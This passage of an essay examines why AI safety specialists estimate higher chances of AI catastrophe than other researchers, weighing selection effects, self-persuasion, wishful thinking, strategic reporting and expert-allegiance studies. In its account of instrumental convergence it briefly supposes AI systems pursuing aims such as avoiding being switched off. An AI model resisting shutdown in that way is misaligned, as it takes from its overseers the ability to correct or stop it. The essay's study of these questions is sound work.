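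If worried researchers did reply more often, the survey's 5% is too high, and the gap between AI researchers and safety specialists is wider than it looks. Non-response could explain the gap only if worried researchers were less likely to reply, and there is a little evidence of that too. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the average rate and gave a higher median, 10%, but correcting for their lower response rate would change the overall result very little.

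### Do worried researchers know more?

Safety specialists might give higher estimates because they know arguments or evidence that other researchers have not seen. Field (2025) tested part of this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking AI experts how well they knew concepts from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning.

Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Field reports that safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample. That is about eight people, because the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of people only if 86 respondents stated their occupation. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme in AI safety, which also funded the survey.

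Many of the experts knew little about AI safety. Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous depend heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. About 63% of respondents had never heard of this concept or had heard only its name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) A third had never heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests, or had heard only its name.

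Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in agreement. Familiarity with other concepts was associated with larger differences on particular questions. For example, 15% of people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans) thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

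Field concludes that some scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The survey can't establish that, because familiarity with the research would correlate with worry whether people found good arguments in it, read it because they were already worried, or repeated its arguments until they were more worried than the arguments justify.

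Philosophy has a similar pattern. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, while most philosophers don't. People who already believe are more likely to choose the subject, so few atheists would conclude that they disbelieve because they know the arguments less well than the specialists do.

The eight safety researchers could also account for most of Field's correlation. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, while academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, these differences alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers.

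The survey's most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts. Inferring from this that people worry about AI because they don't understand how it works would be no better than Field's inference, for the same reason.

Field also had each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and then answer the questions about AI risk again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is evidence against the idea that sceptics are sceptical only because they haven't met the arguments, but it is weak, because only 87 people got that far (around 22 per passage) and reading for less than five minutes is a poor substitute for years of study.

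At the Harvard event, Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between how much attendees had heard about the arguments for AI risk and how likely they thought a catastrophe was before the talk. That doesn't refute Field's result, because selection can hide a correlation as well as create one. Someone who has read little about AI risk but goes to a talk predicting that everyone will die is probably unusually worried for a beginner.

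### Following people as they change roles

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need estimates from the same people before and after they change roles. They could ask doctoral students to estimate the probability of human extinction by a fixed date, then ask again after some had joined AI companies, some had taken up safety work or begun to campaign, and others had done none of these. If selection explained the whole gap, future safety researchers would already give higher estimates as students, and the difference would not grow once they started work. If they began with the same estimates as their classmates and diverged later, something about the work or the campaigning must have changed their minds.

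The comparison with people who did not change roles is essential because a new AI model or a public scare could raise everyone's estimates in the same year. It should include people who wanted the role but didn't get it, such as applicants whom a safety fellowship narrowly rejected. People may apply when their worry is at a temporary peak, then calm down whatever job they end up in. Without the rejected applicants, that decline could hide an increase caused by the work.

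A rise in estimates after joining could still come from learning or persuasion. Researchers would also need to record what people read, what confidential information they saw and how often they argued for a position in public. Campaigning would be an unlikely cause if safety researchers who never campaigned changed their estimates as much as colleagues who campaigned every week. If both groups had seen the same evidence but only the campaigners' estimates rose, self-persuasion would be a much better explanation.

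## Does arguing for a position change what a person believes?

Experimenters can rule out selection by assigning sides at random. If the two sides then hold different beliefs, the assignment is the likely cause. Debating competitions already assign sides this way. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions and found that their beliefs about facts moved towards their assigned side within 15 minutes.

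### Debaters who didn't choose their side

In these competitions, organisers announce a motion, such as one regretting the EU's introduction of freedom of movement, and randomly assign teams to support or oppose it. Debaters have 15 minutes to prepare and may not research the topic. Just before the speeches, Schwardmann and colleagues asked them how likely certain factual statements were to be true. One statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. If true, this would help debaters supporting the motion, but whether it is true doesn't depend on which side they were assigned.

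The researchers gave debaters a chance at a cash prize for accurate estimates. A debater who answered that a statement was r% likely to be true won the prize with probability 1 − (1 − r/100)² if it was true, and 1 − (r/100)² if it was false. People have the best chance of winning if they report what they believe. For example, someone who thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true has a 76% chance of winning if they answer 60%, and a 72% chance if they answer 80%.

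At the start of the competition, the two sides' factual beliefs were the same on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters supporting the motion gave statements that favored it a probability 7 percentage points higher than their opponents did. After an hour of debate the gap was 5 points, a drop small enough to be chance. The debaters had been listening, since they could name more arguments for the other side than before. They also predicted whether the supporting side would win most of the debates in other rooms, and the gap between the sides' predictions was 6 points before the debate and 8 points after it. The next day, the effect on factual beliefs was still about 80% of its post-debate size.

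A gap of 7 points between opposing sides means each side moved by less than that. At the two online competitions, adjudicators who argued for neither side gave an average of 54.6%, between the two sides' averages of 51.5% and 60.5%. Taking a side therefore seems to have moved people by about three to six points. On the motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the effect was more than three times the average.

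Debaters may have shaded their answers out of loyalty to their team, and the payments gave them little reason not to. Under the prize formula, exaggerating by 7 points lowers the chance of winning by only half a percentage point, which is worth about 25 cents when the prize is €50, so it is unsurprising that raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. Debaters also readily credited the other side with more arguments after the debate. This is better evidence that their beliefs were sincere, because people trying to look loyal probably wouldn't do it.

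The researchers attribute part of the shift to preparation. Debaters look for arguments for their own side, then fail to allow for how one-sided their search was. A campaigner who spends years collecting reasons to worry about AI, or reasons not to, could make the same mistake.

### The same file, read from two sides

Bargaining experiments have produced larger effects. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes one version, in which pairs of students read the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Both then guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file. Close guesses earned them money or marks towards their grade. In the team's earlier experiments, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'.

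The team also told some people their role before they read the file and others only afterward. The two sides disagreed much more when they knew their roles before reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and got largely the same result, although Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the effect in the repeat was about half the original size.

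This result suggests that it matters whether an AI researcher takes a side before or after learning the arguments. Someone who studies the arguments for years before campaigning resembles the students who read the file first, while a newcomer who learns the arguments after joining a safety group or an AI company resembles the students who already knew their role.

Warning people about the bias didn't help. Participants who learned about it expected their opponents to be biased, but seemed to think that they themselves weren't. But in an experiment with 98 business students, Babcock and colleagues found that asking people to write down the weaknesses in their own case cut the average gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%.

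These students were playing people with their own money at stake, whereas a campaigner is more like a lawyer. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned 391 law students to argue for one side of a Supreme Court case or to play a judge. After the argument, 50% of those who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of the judges and 20% of those who had represented the defendant. Reminding students to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference.

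A 30-point gap in yes-or-no predictions could come from much smaller differences in students' probabilities, because a student who moves from 48% to 52% switches from predicting a loss to predicting a win. Spamann points out that the result is also consistent with 70% of the students being unbiased.

Engel and Glöckner (2013), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, assigned people to act as prosecutors or defence counsel and asked them to predict the ruling after they had stopped playing the role. Their predictions still favoured the side they had played, even when they could earn a substantial sum for accuracy. They had little reason left to favour that side, so they probably weren't misreporting their beliefs strategically. Playing the role seems to have changed how strong the case looked to them.

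### Does wanting an outcome make it seem likelier?

Many people who build AI never argue about its risks in public, but they may still want to believe that their work is safe. People often expect the outcome they want. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. This doesn't prove wishful thinking, since some voters may have backed a candidate because they expected him to win.

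*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviews experiments that avoid this problem. The experimenters chose which outcome participants would want, usually by attaching a reward to it. In a typical study, people predicted whether they would draw a marked card from a deck, knowing that the card would win them money in some rounds and lose them money in others.

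The results depended heavily on how the experimenters asked the question. When participants had to say whether the card would come up, the average effect was equivalent to 60% saying yes when the card would win them money and 40% saying yes when it would cost them money. When participants in games of chance gave a probability or rated their confidence, the average effect was 0.01 standard deviations, which is practically zero. In more realistic situations, such as darts matches and trivia contests, the average effect was 0.20 standard deviations, which is small and based on only five experiments with conflicting results.

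One likely reason for the difference is that people who must guess between two equally likely outcomes lose nothing by guessing the one they want. An estimate of AI catastrophe is a probability, so the weaker results are the ones that apply to builders.

They may still understate the problem. Krizan and Windschitl argue that people restrain their wishful thinking when they expect someone to check their answer. A card player learns the result within seconds, but an AI builder who gives a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 won't be proved wrong any time soon. Wishful thinking also depends on how clear the evidence is. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues had students predict the winners of miniature car races and found more wishful thinking when the two cars looked equally fast. Those were yes-or-no predictions, but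 experts estimating AI risk also have to judge evidence that doesn't clearly favour one answer.

Fear appears to produce wishful thinking more reliably than hope does. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 1,714 participants, who earned a bonus for correctly saying which of two patterns had appeared on a screen. In each trial, one of the patterns carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or a loss of money. Participants' answers did not affect whether the shock or loss happened, so they had no reason to misreport what they saw. But they were less accurate when the threatening pattern appeared, and the gap was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart.

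In the first three experiments, raising the bonus made people slower, and they said they were more focused, but it didn't reduce their wishful thinking. In the fourth, participants could study the pattern for as long as they liked, and higher bonuses reduced wishful thinking among those who used the time to become more accurate. Money seems to help only when extra effort can make the evidence clearer, so paying an AI expert to think harder about extinction might do little to reduce wishful thinking.

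The effect disappeared when Engelmann and colleagues described the money as a possible gain instead of a possible loss, and participants became slightly pessimistic. This makes it harder to apply the findings to builders. Dread of extinction might lower a builder's estimate, but campaigners presumably dread extinction too, so it wouldn't by itself separate the two groups. Builders also have salaries, shares and pride in their work. The experiments give little reason to expect bias if builders think of these as future gains, but more reason to expect their estimates to be too low if they think of them as things they could lose.

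### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

Kestin and Soares also used their poll at the Harvard event to measure how attendees' estimates of AI catastrophe changed, by asking the same questions before and after. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, responded to Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35 more, and then took questions from the audience. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 had answers that could be matched across the two polls.

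Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the mean, calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose by only 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard only "a little" about the arguments before, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers may have changed their estimates more because more of the material was new to them, or because they were easier to sway.

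The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have raised their answers because they sensed what the speaker wanted, or because answering the first poll had made them think again. An experiment could have randomly assigned half the volunteers to a talk on another subject, or to one by a critic of Soares's position. Soares also had a stake in the result, since he gave the talk and co-wrote both the study and the book under discussion.

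Even with a control group, the study would measure persuasion rather than self-persuasion, because the audience listened to a case without having to make one. If someone's estimate rises because they hear a good argument, that isn't the kind of bias at issue here.

### From debaters to AI researchers

No known experiment has randomly assigned AI experts to argue that the risk of catastrophe is high or low and then measured their estimates. Field came closest by randomly assigning experts a short passage to read, but reading a passage is a much weaker treatment than defending it against an opponent. The case that campaigning changes experts' estimates therefore rests on studies of debaters and students, whose situations differ from those of AI experts in several ways.

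AI campaigners choose their side, so one who already puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% may have less room to persuade themselves than a debater who has to defend a view they never held. But debaters also get to argue against their own opinions, which campaigners rarely do. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters' political leanings had less influence on their factual beliefs after the debates, while the gap between assigned sides largely remained. They suggest that disagreement persists when people keep having to defend the same position, as campaigners do for years.

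It is unclear how much those extra years matter. Spamann found a gap of about 30 points whether students received their role half an hour or less before arguing or had it for five days. An earlier study that Spamann reviews found a similar bias in students who had typically spent over 30 hours on a case. The bias may therefore appear quickly and then level off. But none of these students had built a career on their assigned side, whereas a campaigner's reputation, friendships and income can all come to depend on one position.

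Expertise might offer some protection. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median years of experience, compared with 10 among the others. But experience made no difference to the gap in confidence that their side of the motion would win elsewhere, and it was experience in debating, not in the subjects of the motions. An AI researcher's technical knowledge should help with questions that have a clear answer, such as how a model performs on a test, but it may help much less with whether humans will keep control of machines that don't exist yet.

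As a rough estimate, self-persuasion would have to be several times stronger in a career than in these experiments to explain the whole gap. At the online debating competitions, the two sides' averages of 51.5% and 60.5% differ 1.4-fold in odds, and the same change in odds would raise a 5% estimate of catastrophe to about 7%. Adding the nine points directly would raise it to 14%. Taking the plaintiff's side nearly doubled the predicted award, and doubling the 5% estimate would give 10%. All three results are well below the 25% median among the AI safety leaders at the Summit on Existential Security, even though they use the full difference between opposing sides and most AI researchers in the 5% group weren't campaigning for less concern.

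## Do people state the number they believe?

An expert with an unbiased belief can still give a biased number. Suppose a safety researcher believes the chance of AI catastrophe is 10%, but tells a Senate committee it is 30% because they fear 10% won't persuade anyone to act. This is called strategic reporting. If the researcher had convinced themselves that the chance was 30%, they would tell a close friend 30% too.

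People who campaign for more concern about AI risk have reasons to state a higher or lower number than they believe. A high number such as 60% may frighten an audience into acting, but it can also make the speaker sound like a crank. Calling a 5% risk unacceptable sounds more like a careful scientist. People who campaign for less concern may find that 0% makes a better slogan but 1% sounds fairer. AI builders may understate the risk to protect a product, or overstate it to advertise the product's power.

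### The charge that warnings are marketing

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that the industry's warnings are marketing. He calls them "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. But Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger speak in good faith, and Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not".

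To show that people are misreporting their estimates, a critic would need evidence that they privately believe a different number. Showing that a warning raised a share price isn't enough, because a sincere warning can do that too.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, made public on 26 October, illustrates how hard it is to infer motives from a warning. The company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted over 90 pages of risk factors, about a third of the filing. At almost 70,000 words, they are more than four times as long as Meta's were.

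Shareholders can sue a company that hides a known risk, so its lawyers have good reason to list even remote ones. The warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was advertising. It is also weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, since a risk that "could" happen might have a probability of 0.1% or 25%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) made the opposite complaint about the same filing, that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

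### What the replies establish

One reply to the charge that warnings about AI are marketing is that some people have given up money to make them. Coxon, who left Anthropic two months before his shares vested, told Axios that he no longer had anything "to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Someone who only wanted to promote the company would have stayed to collect the shares, so his leaving is decent evidence that he was sincere about Anthropic. But he also has OpenAI shares, which could rise in value because of talk of all-powerful AI.

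We also can't infer from his sacrifice what probability he believes, because a person might give up shares over a 2% chance of extinction as readily as over a 50% chance. His sacrifice is weak evidence about other people who resigned over safety. Axios notes that they had worked for years and presumably left after their shares vested.

Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the company's listing brought in billions. Nobody can make the trade Thomas describes, so he risks nothing by offering it. But keeping the shares doesn't prove that he is insincere, because an employee may think that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that the chance would be higher if only less careful companies built it.

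Anonymous surveys are a better reply to the charge that high estimates are marketing. AI Impacts did not publish names with the answers to its 2023 survey, yet 38% of the researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The median among academics was no lower than the median in industry. Marketing therefore can't be the main reason that estimates around 10% are common. A particular executive could still be insincere, since a company could cynically repeat a number that other people honestly believe.

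Anonymous respondents also still have one motive to exaggerate, because they know the overall result may make headlines. But one person can change that result only slightly. If one of the 59 respondents at the Summit on Existential Security had said 90% instead of 20%, the mean would have risen by 1.2 percentage points and the median by little or nothing. In the AI Impacts survey, the same exaggeration would have raised the mean by less than 0.03 points.

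Coxon replies that executives soften their words for the press. Marcus rejects Coxon's forecast but accepts that Coxon is probably in a position to say what people at the two companies think. Others have partly corroborated Coxon's account. Anna Wang, who has worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called his fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers", and Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, said that many researchers share it, Zeteo reported.

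None of them has compared an executive's private number with a public one. Softer phrasing doesn't necessarily mean a lower number, since someone who believes 10% can truthfully speak of "serious risks" to a reporter and admit to a colleague that they are frightened. The claim also can't apply equally to every executive, since Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has publicly put his p(doom) between 10% and 25%.

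### Public and anonymous answers

If experts lower their numbers in public, their anonymous estimates should be higher. Rob Bensinger suspected this when he ran the 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term risks from AI. One reader compared the survey's results with about 15 earlier estimates, many of them public statements by individuals, and found that the results ranked roughly fourth highest. That ranking fits Bensinger's suspicion, but three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower estimates than his.

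One of those surveys makes the comparison especially difficult. It had 75 respondents, some from the same organisations. Their median estimate for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, compared with 30% for the closest question in Bensinger's survey. The question with the 10% median counted deliberate misuse as well as accidents, so one might have expected its median to be higher.

Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff tend to be very pessimistic about AI. He warned that respondents might have raised their answers because they knew he thought the risk was high. Five of the 27 people who named their employer also worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. The five MIRI employees gave a median of 70%, but the overall median fell only to 26% when they and everyone who named no employer were excluded.

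The answer format may have mattered more. Bensinger asked for a probability, while the other survey had respondents choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%. Such a list could lead respondents to think that low answers are normal. The two anonymous surveys differ in so many ways that comparing either with public statements can't isolate the effect of anonymity.

There is some direct testimony that experts adjust their numbers to suit an audience. In the discussion of Bensinger's survey, one participant recalled talking to people who might be put off by a high probability of transformative AI within ten years, and giving them unusually low ones. The participant hadn't meant to, and noticed only after two such conversations.

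The 2026 summit results include only attendees who agreed to have their answers shared, so they can't settle whether people state the number they believe. The published median is too low if attendees with very high estimates declined to share them for fear of looking foolish, and too high if those attendees were keener than others to publicise their views. Researchers could measure the effect of publicity by telling a random half of survey respondents that their names would be published with their answers and promising the other half anonymity.

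### Forecasters who gain from attention

Economists have studied strategic reporting in forecasts of economic growth, which they can check within a year or two. In *Rational Bias In Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) modelled forecasters whose pay depends on their accuracy and on the publicity their firm gets when they are right. In the model, forecasters with identical beliefs publish different forecasts.

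Suppose ten forecasters all believe that growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 30% chance of being 3% and a 20% chance of being 1%. Those who name the right figure split the publicity equally. If all ten say 2%, each can expect 5% of the publicity, while anyone who switches to 3% has a 30% chance of getting all of it. Forecasters keep moving to less crowded figures until five say 2%, three say 3% and two say 1%. Each can then expect 10% of the publicity, and nobody would gain by switching. To an outsider, the forecasters would seem to disagree about growth, even though they all hold the same beliefs.

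Laster and colleagues compared the model with twenty years of forecasts from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a regular survey of professional forecasters. The consensus forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, but many forecasters regularly strayed far from it. The distance varied by industry, as the model predicts if firms in some industries value publicity more than firms in others. This evidence is suggestive, but firms that want attention may also hire economists who sincerely hold unusual views.

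A forecaster who wants to look well informed may instead move towards the common view. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, bring this motive and the contest for attention into a single model. The reasoning is easiest to follow with numbers:

1. Everyone expects growth of 2%, but one forecaster has private data pointing to 4%. Giving the two equal weight, the forecaster believes 3%.
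2. If the forecaster says 3%, an audience that assumes honesty can work backwards and infer that the data pointed to 4%.
3. The forecaster expects growth to turn out at 3%, so data pointing to 4% will probably look wrong. Data pointing to 3% would look better.
4. The forecaster therefore says 2.5%, which leads the audience to infer data pointing to 3%.

Slanting a forecast works only while the audience assumes that forecasters are honest. Once people expect slanted forecasts, they adjust for the slant, and forecasters can credibly convey only rough information, such as whether their data show high or low growth.

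Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested a similar model in the laboratory and report in *Looking into Crystal Balls* that people were more likely to tell the truth when the outcome was more uncertain. An outcome is uncertain in this sense when the possibilities are about equally likely, and most AI researchers don't see catastrophe that way. Suppose everyone starts with a 5% chance of catastrophe, and a researcher gets a warning sign from a source that is right 70% of the time. The researcher's estimate should rise to about 11%. But if asked only whether a catastrophe will happen, they will still usually look better informed by saying no.

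These models suggest that campaigners competing for attention will shift their stated estimates away from the common view, while researchers protecting a reputation will shift theirs towards it. This would produce a gap in the same direction as the one between AI safety specialists and other AI researchers, but the models can't predict its size. In both models, forecasters are also judged on the eventual outcome, whereas a person who gives a p(doom) gets attention straight away and may never have the estimate checked.

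### Paying for the honest number

The usual remedy for strategic reporting is a proper scoring rule, which rewards people most on average for stating the probability they believe. The prize formula in the debating experiment worked this way. The Brier score, another example, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If someone believes the chance of catastrophe is 10%, their expected penalty for stating a probability q is 0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × q².

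| Stated probability | Penalty if catastrophe happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1000 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0925 |
| 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1125 |

Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe but, as with the debaters, a small lie raises it only slightly. If a forecaster starts with $1,000 and loses $1,000 multiplied by the penalty, saying 25% when they believe 10% costs them an extra $22.50 on average. A campaigner who thinks the higher number might change a law would gladly pay that.

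The rule fails for human extinction because forecasters can be paid only if humanity survives. The penalty in that case is q², so forecasters minimize it by stating 0%, whatever they believe. Paying people for accurate extinction forecasts would reward them for understating the risk. The problem is smaller for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because most forecasters would survive and could be paid, though perhaps not for decades.

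### Scoring answers against other answers

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median estimate. The organisers can score these predictions within days. If the teams can't communicate, and each believes the other is working carefully towards the truth, a team's best guess about the other's answer should be its own best estimate of the truth.

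Karger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which forecasters who predicted each other's answers were often as accurate as forecasters who predicted the events themselves. Researchers could check the answers to the questions in those experiments. But for extinction, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the teams "may reflect shared misconceptions".

Suppose both teams are made up of safety specialists who know that their colleagues usually say 25%. A member who believes the risk is 5% will score best by predicting 25%, and the organisers will see two teams in close agreement. Published surveys make this worse by giving everyone an obvious number to copy. Karger and colleagues say that reciprocal scoring fails if forecasters can take such shortcuts, and that teams must not know each other's starting views.

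Bayesian truth serum, a related method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks people to give their own answer and predict how others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40% of respondents say the risk is above 10%, but the group predicted only 25% would, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is above 10% will tend to expect that belief to be more common than other people expect, and so should expect an honest answer to earn the bonus.

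Honesty is the best strategy only if most other respondents are also honest, so a group of campaigners who agreed to exaggerate could defeat the method. The method also can't correct sincere mistakes. If a poor argument has persuaded 40% of respondents, they earn the bonus just as they would if the argument were good. The same is true of a campaigner who has argued for an estimate of 30% so often that they now believe it.

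## What happened in other fields when experts had a stake?

In 2013 the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues published an experiment that randomly assigned practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to work for the prosecution or the defence. They scored how dangerous the same offenders were from the same files, but those who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The participants were professionals doing paid work in their own field, whereas most debating and bargaining experiments use students.

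### Forensic experts hired by chance

Murrie's team offered free training in two standard tools for assessing sex offenders to experts who agreed to return a few weeks later and score some files. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 experts from 15 states took the training and 108 came back. (Short (2024), in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*, puts the number at 99.) Each expert spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defence. The lawyer's pitch was mild. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the defence version included remarks such as "not every sex offender really poses a high risk of reoffending". The experts earned $400, and the lawyer hinted at more paid work to come. Only four experts guessed that the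 case was fake.

With one of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), experts judge traits such as lack of remorse and give a total score of up to 40. The other, the Static-99R, is based mostly on facts such as an offender's age and previous convictions. On the three main cases, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defense's experts did.

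Psychologists often express such a gap as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. Short reports values of 0.55 to 0.85 for the PCL-R and 0.14 to 0.42 for the Static-99R, and describes the Static-99R values as too small to rule out chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher PCL-R score than a randomly chosen defence expert 65% to 73% of the time. The figure would be 54% to 62% for the Static-99R, and 50% if there were no bias.

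In 29% of all possible pairings, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points above the defence's expert. An average difference of three points between the sides and these values of *d* imply a spread of about four points among experts on the same side. With that spread, roughly 16% of pairings would show a six-point gap in that direction even if the two sides had the same average. Marcus Boccaccini, who ran the study with Murrie, told Pacific Standard that normal variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairings, which makes the effect of working for a side look larger than it was.

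PCL-R scores probably moved more because scoring the PCL-R takes more subjective judgment. Two experts who read that an offender apologised can disagree about whether the apology was sincere, but they usually agree on the number of convictions. McAuliff and Arter found something similar when they randomly assigned experts to a side and asked them to assess a police interview with a child. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* quotes their conclusion that bias towards the hiring side may be more likely when the evidence is "not blatantly flawed".

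The Static-99R is a tool that counts facts, but an expert must choose a comparison group and a time period to turn its score into a probability of reoffending. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* reports that defence evaluators favoured five-year reoffending rates from a routine sample, while prosecution evaluators favoured ten-year rates from a high-risk sample. The evaluators were not randomly assigned to a side, so they may have had these preferences before they began working for that side.

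This kind of bias does not always appear. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, randomly assigned 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to work for the defence, the prosecution or the court. The three groups did not differ significantly in how credible they found a child's allegation of abuse, but the defence group emphasised evidence against the allegation more than the prosecution group did. A structured method for weighing the evidence made no detectable difference. Participants received a voucher for €5 or €7 and had no prospect of further work, so they had much less at stake than Murrie's experts.

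In real cases, lawyers also choose their experts and experts choose their clients. Short cites an earlier study of 23 trials in Texas in which the gap between the two sides' PCL-R scores was larger than in the experiment (*d* = 1.03). Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose death penalty cases they would take, and found direct evidence of self-selection. Most (140) would work for anyone. Another 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and their average support for the death penalty was 2.04 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 3.33 among the 140. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. Selection and distorted judgement therefore both occur in this profession, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

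The experts were poor judges of who was biased. When Murrie and Boccaccini sent participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to bias, public employees blamed private practitioners and older experts blamed younger ones. An AI researcher's assurance that their job doesn't affect their estimates is probably about as unreliable.

### Scientists and their employers

Many experts work for an employer that has a stake in the answer but has not told them to argue for it. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic) summarises a survey of 170 American toxicologists, first published in 1992 under Neil's earlier surname, Kraus. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as less harmful than university and government toxicologists did. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues later surveyed toxicologists in Canada (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and Britain (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996). The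 table shows the percentage who agreed with two statements about animal tests.

| Survey | Statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | If a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will in humans | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | Same statement | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | Same statement | 30% | 39% | 35% |
| Canada | An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | 68% | 72% | 68% |
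| Britain | Same statement | 52% | 37% | 50% |

In Canada, industry toxicologists were about as trusting of animal tests as everyone else on the general statement, but less trusting on the one about cancer. In Britain, they were more trusting than academics on the general statement and less trusting on the one about cancer. Neil and colleagues report the same reversal in the United States. A general distrust of animal tests would have made industry toxicologists more sceptical than their colleagues about both statements. The pattern looks more like motivated reasoning, because a finding of cancer is the result that costs a chemical company money.

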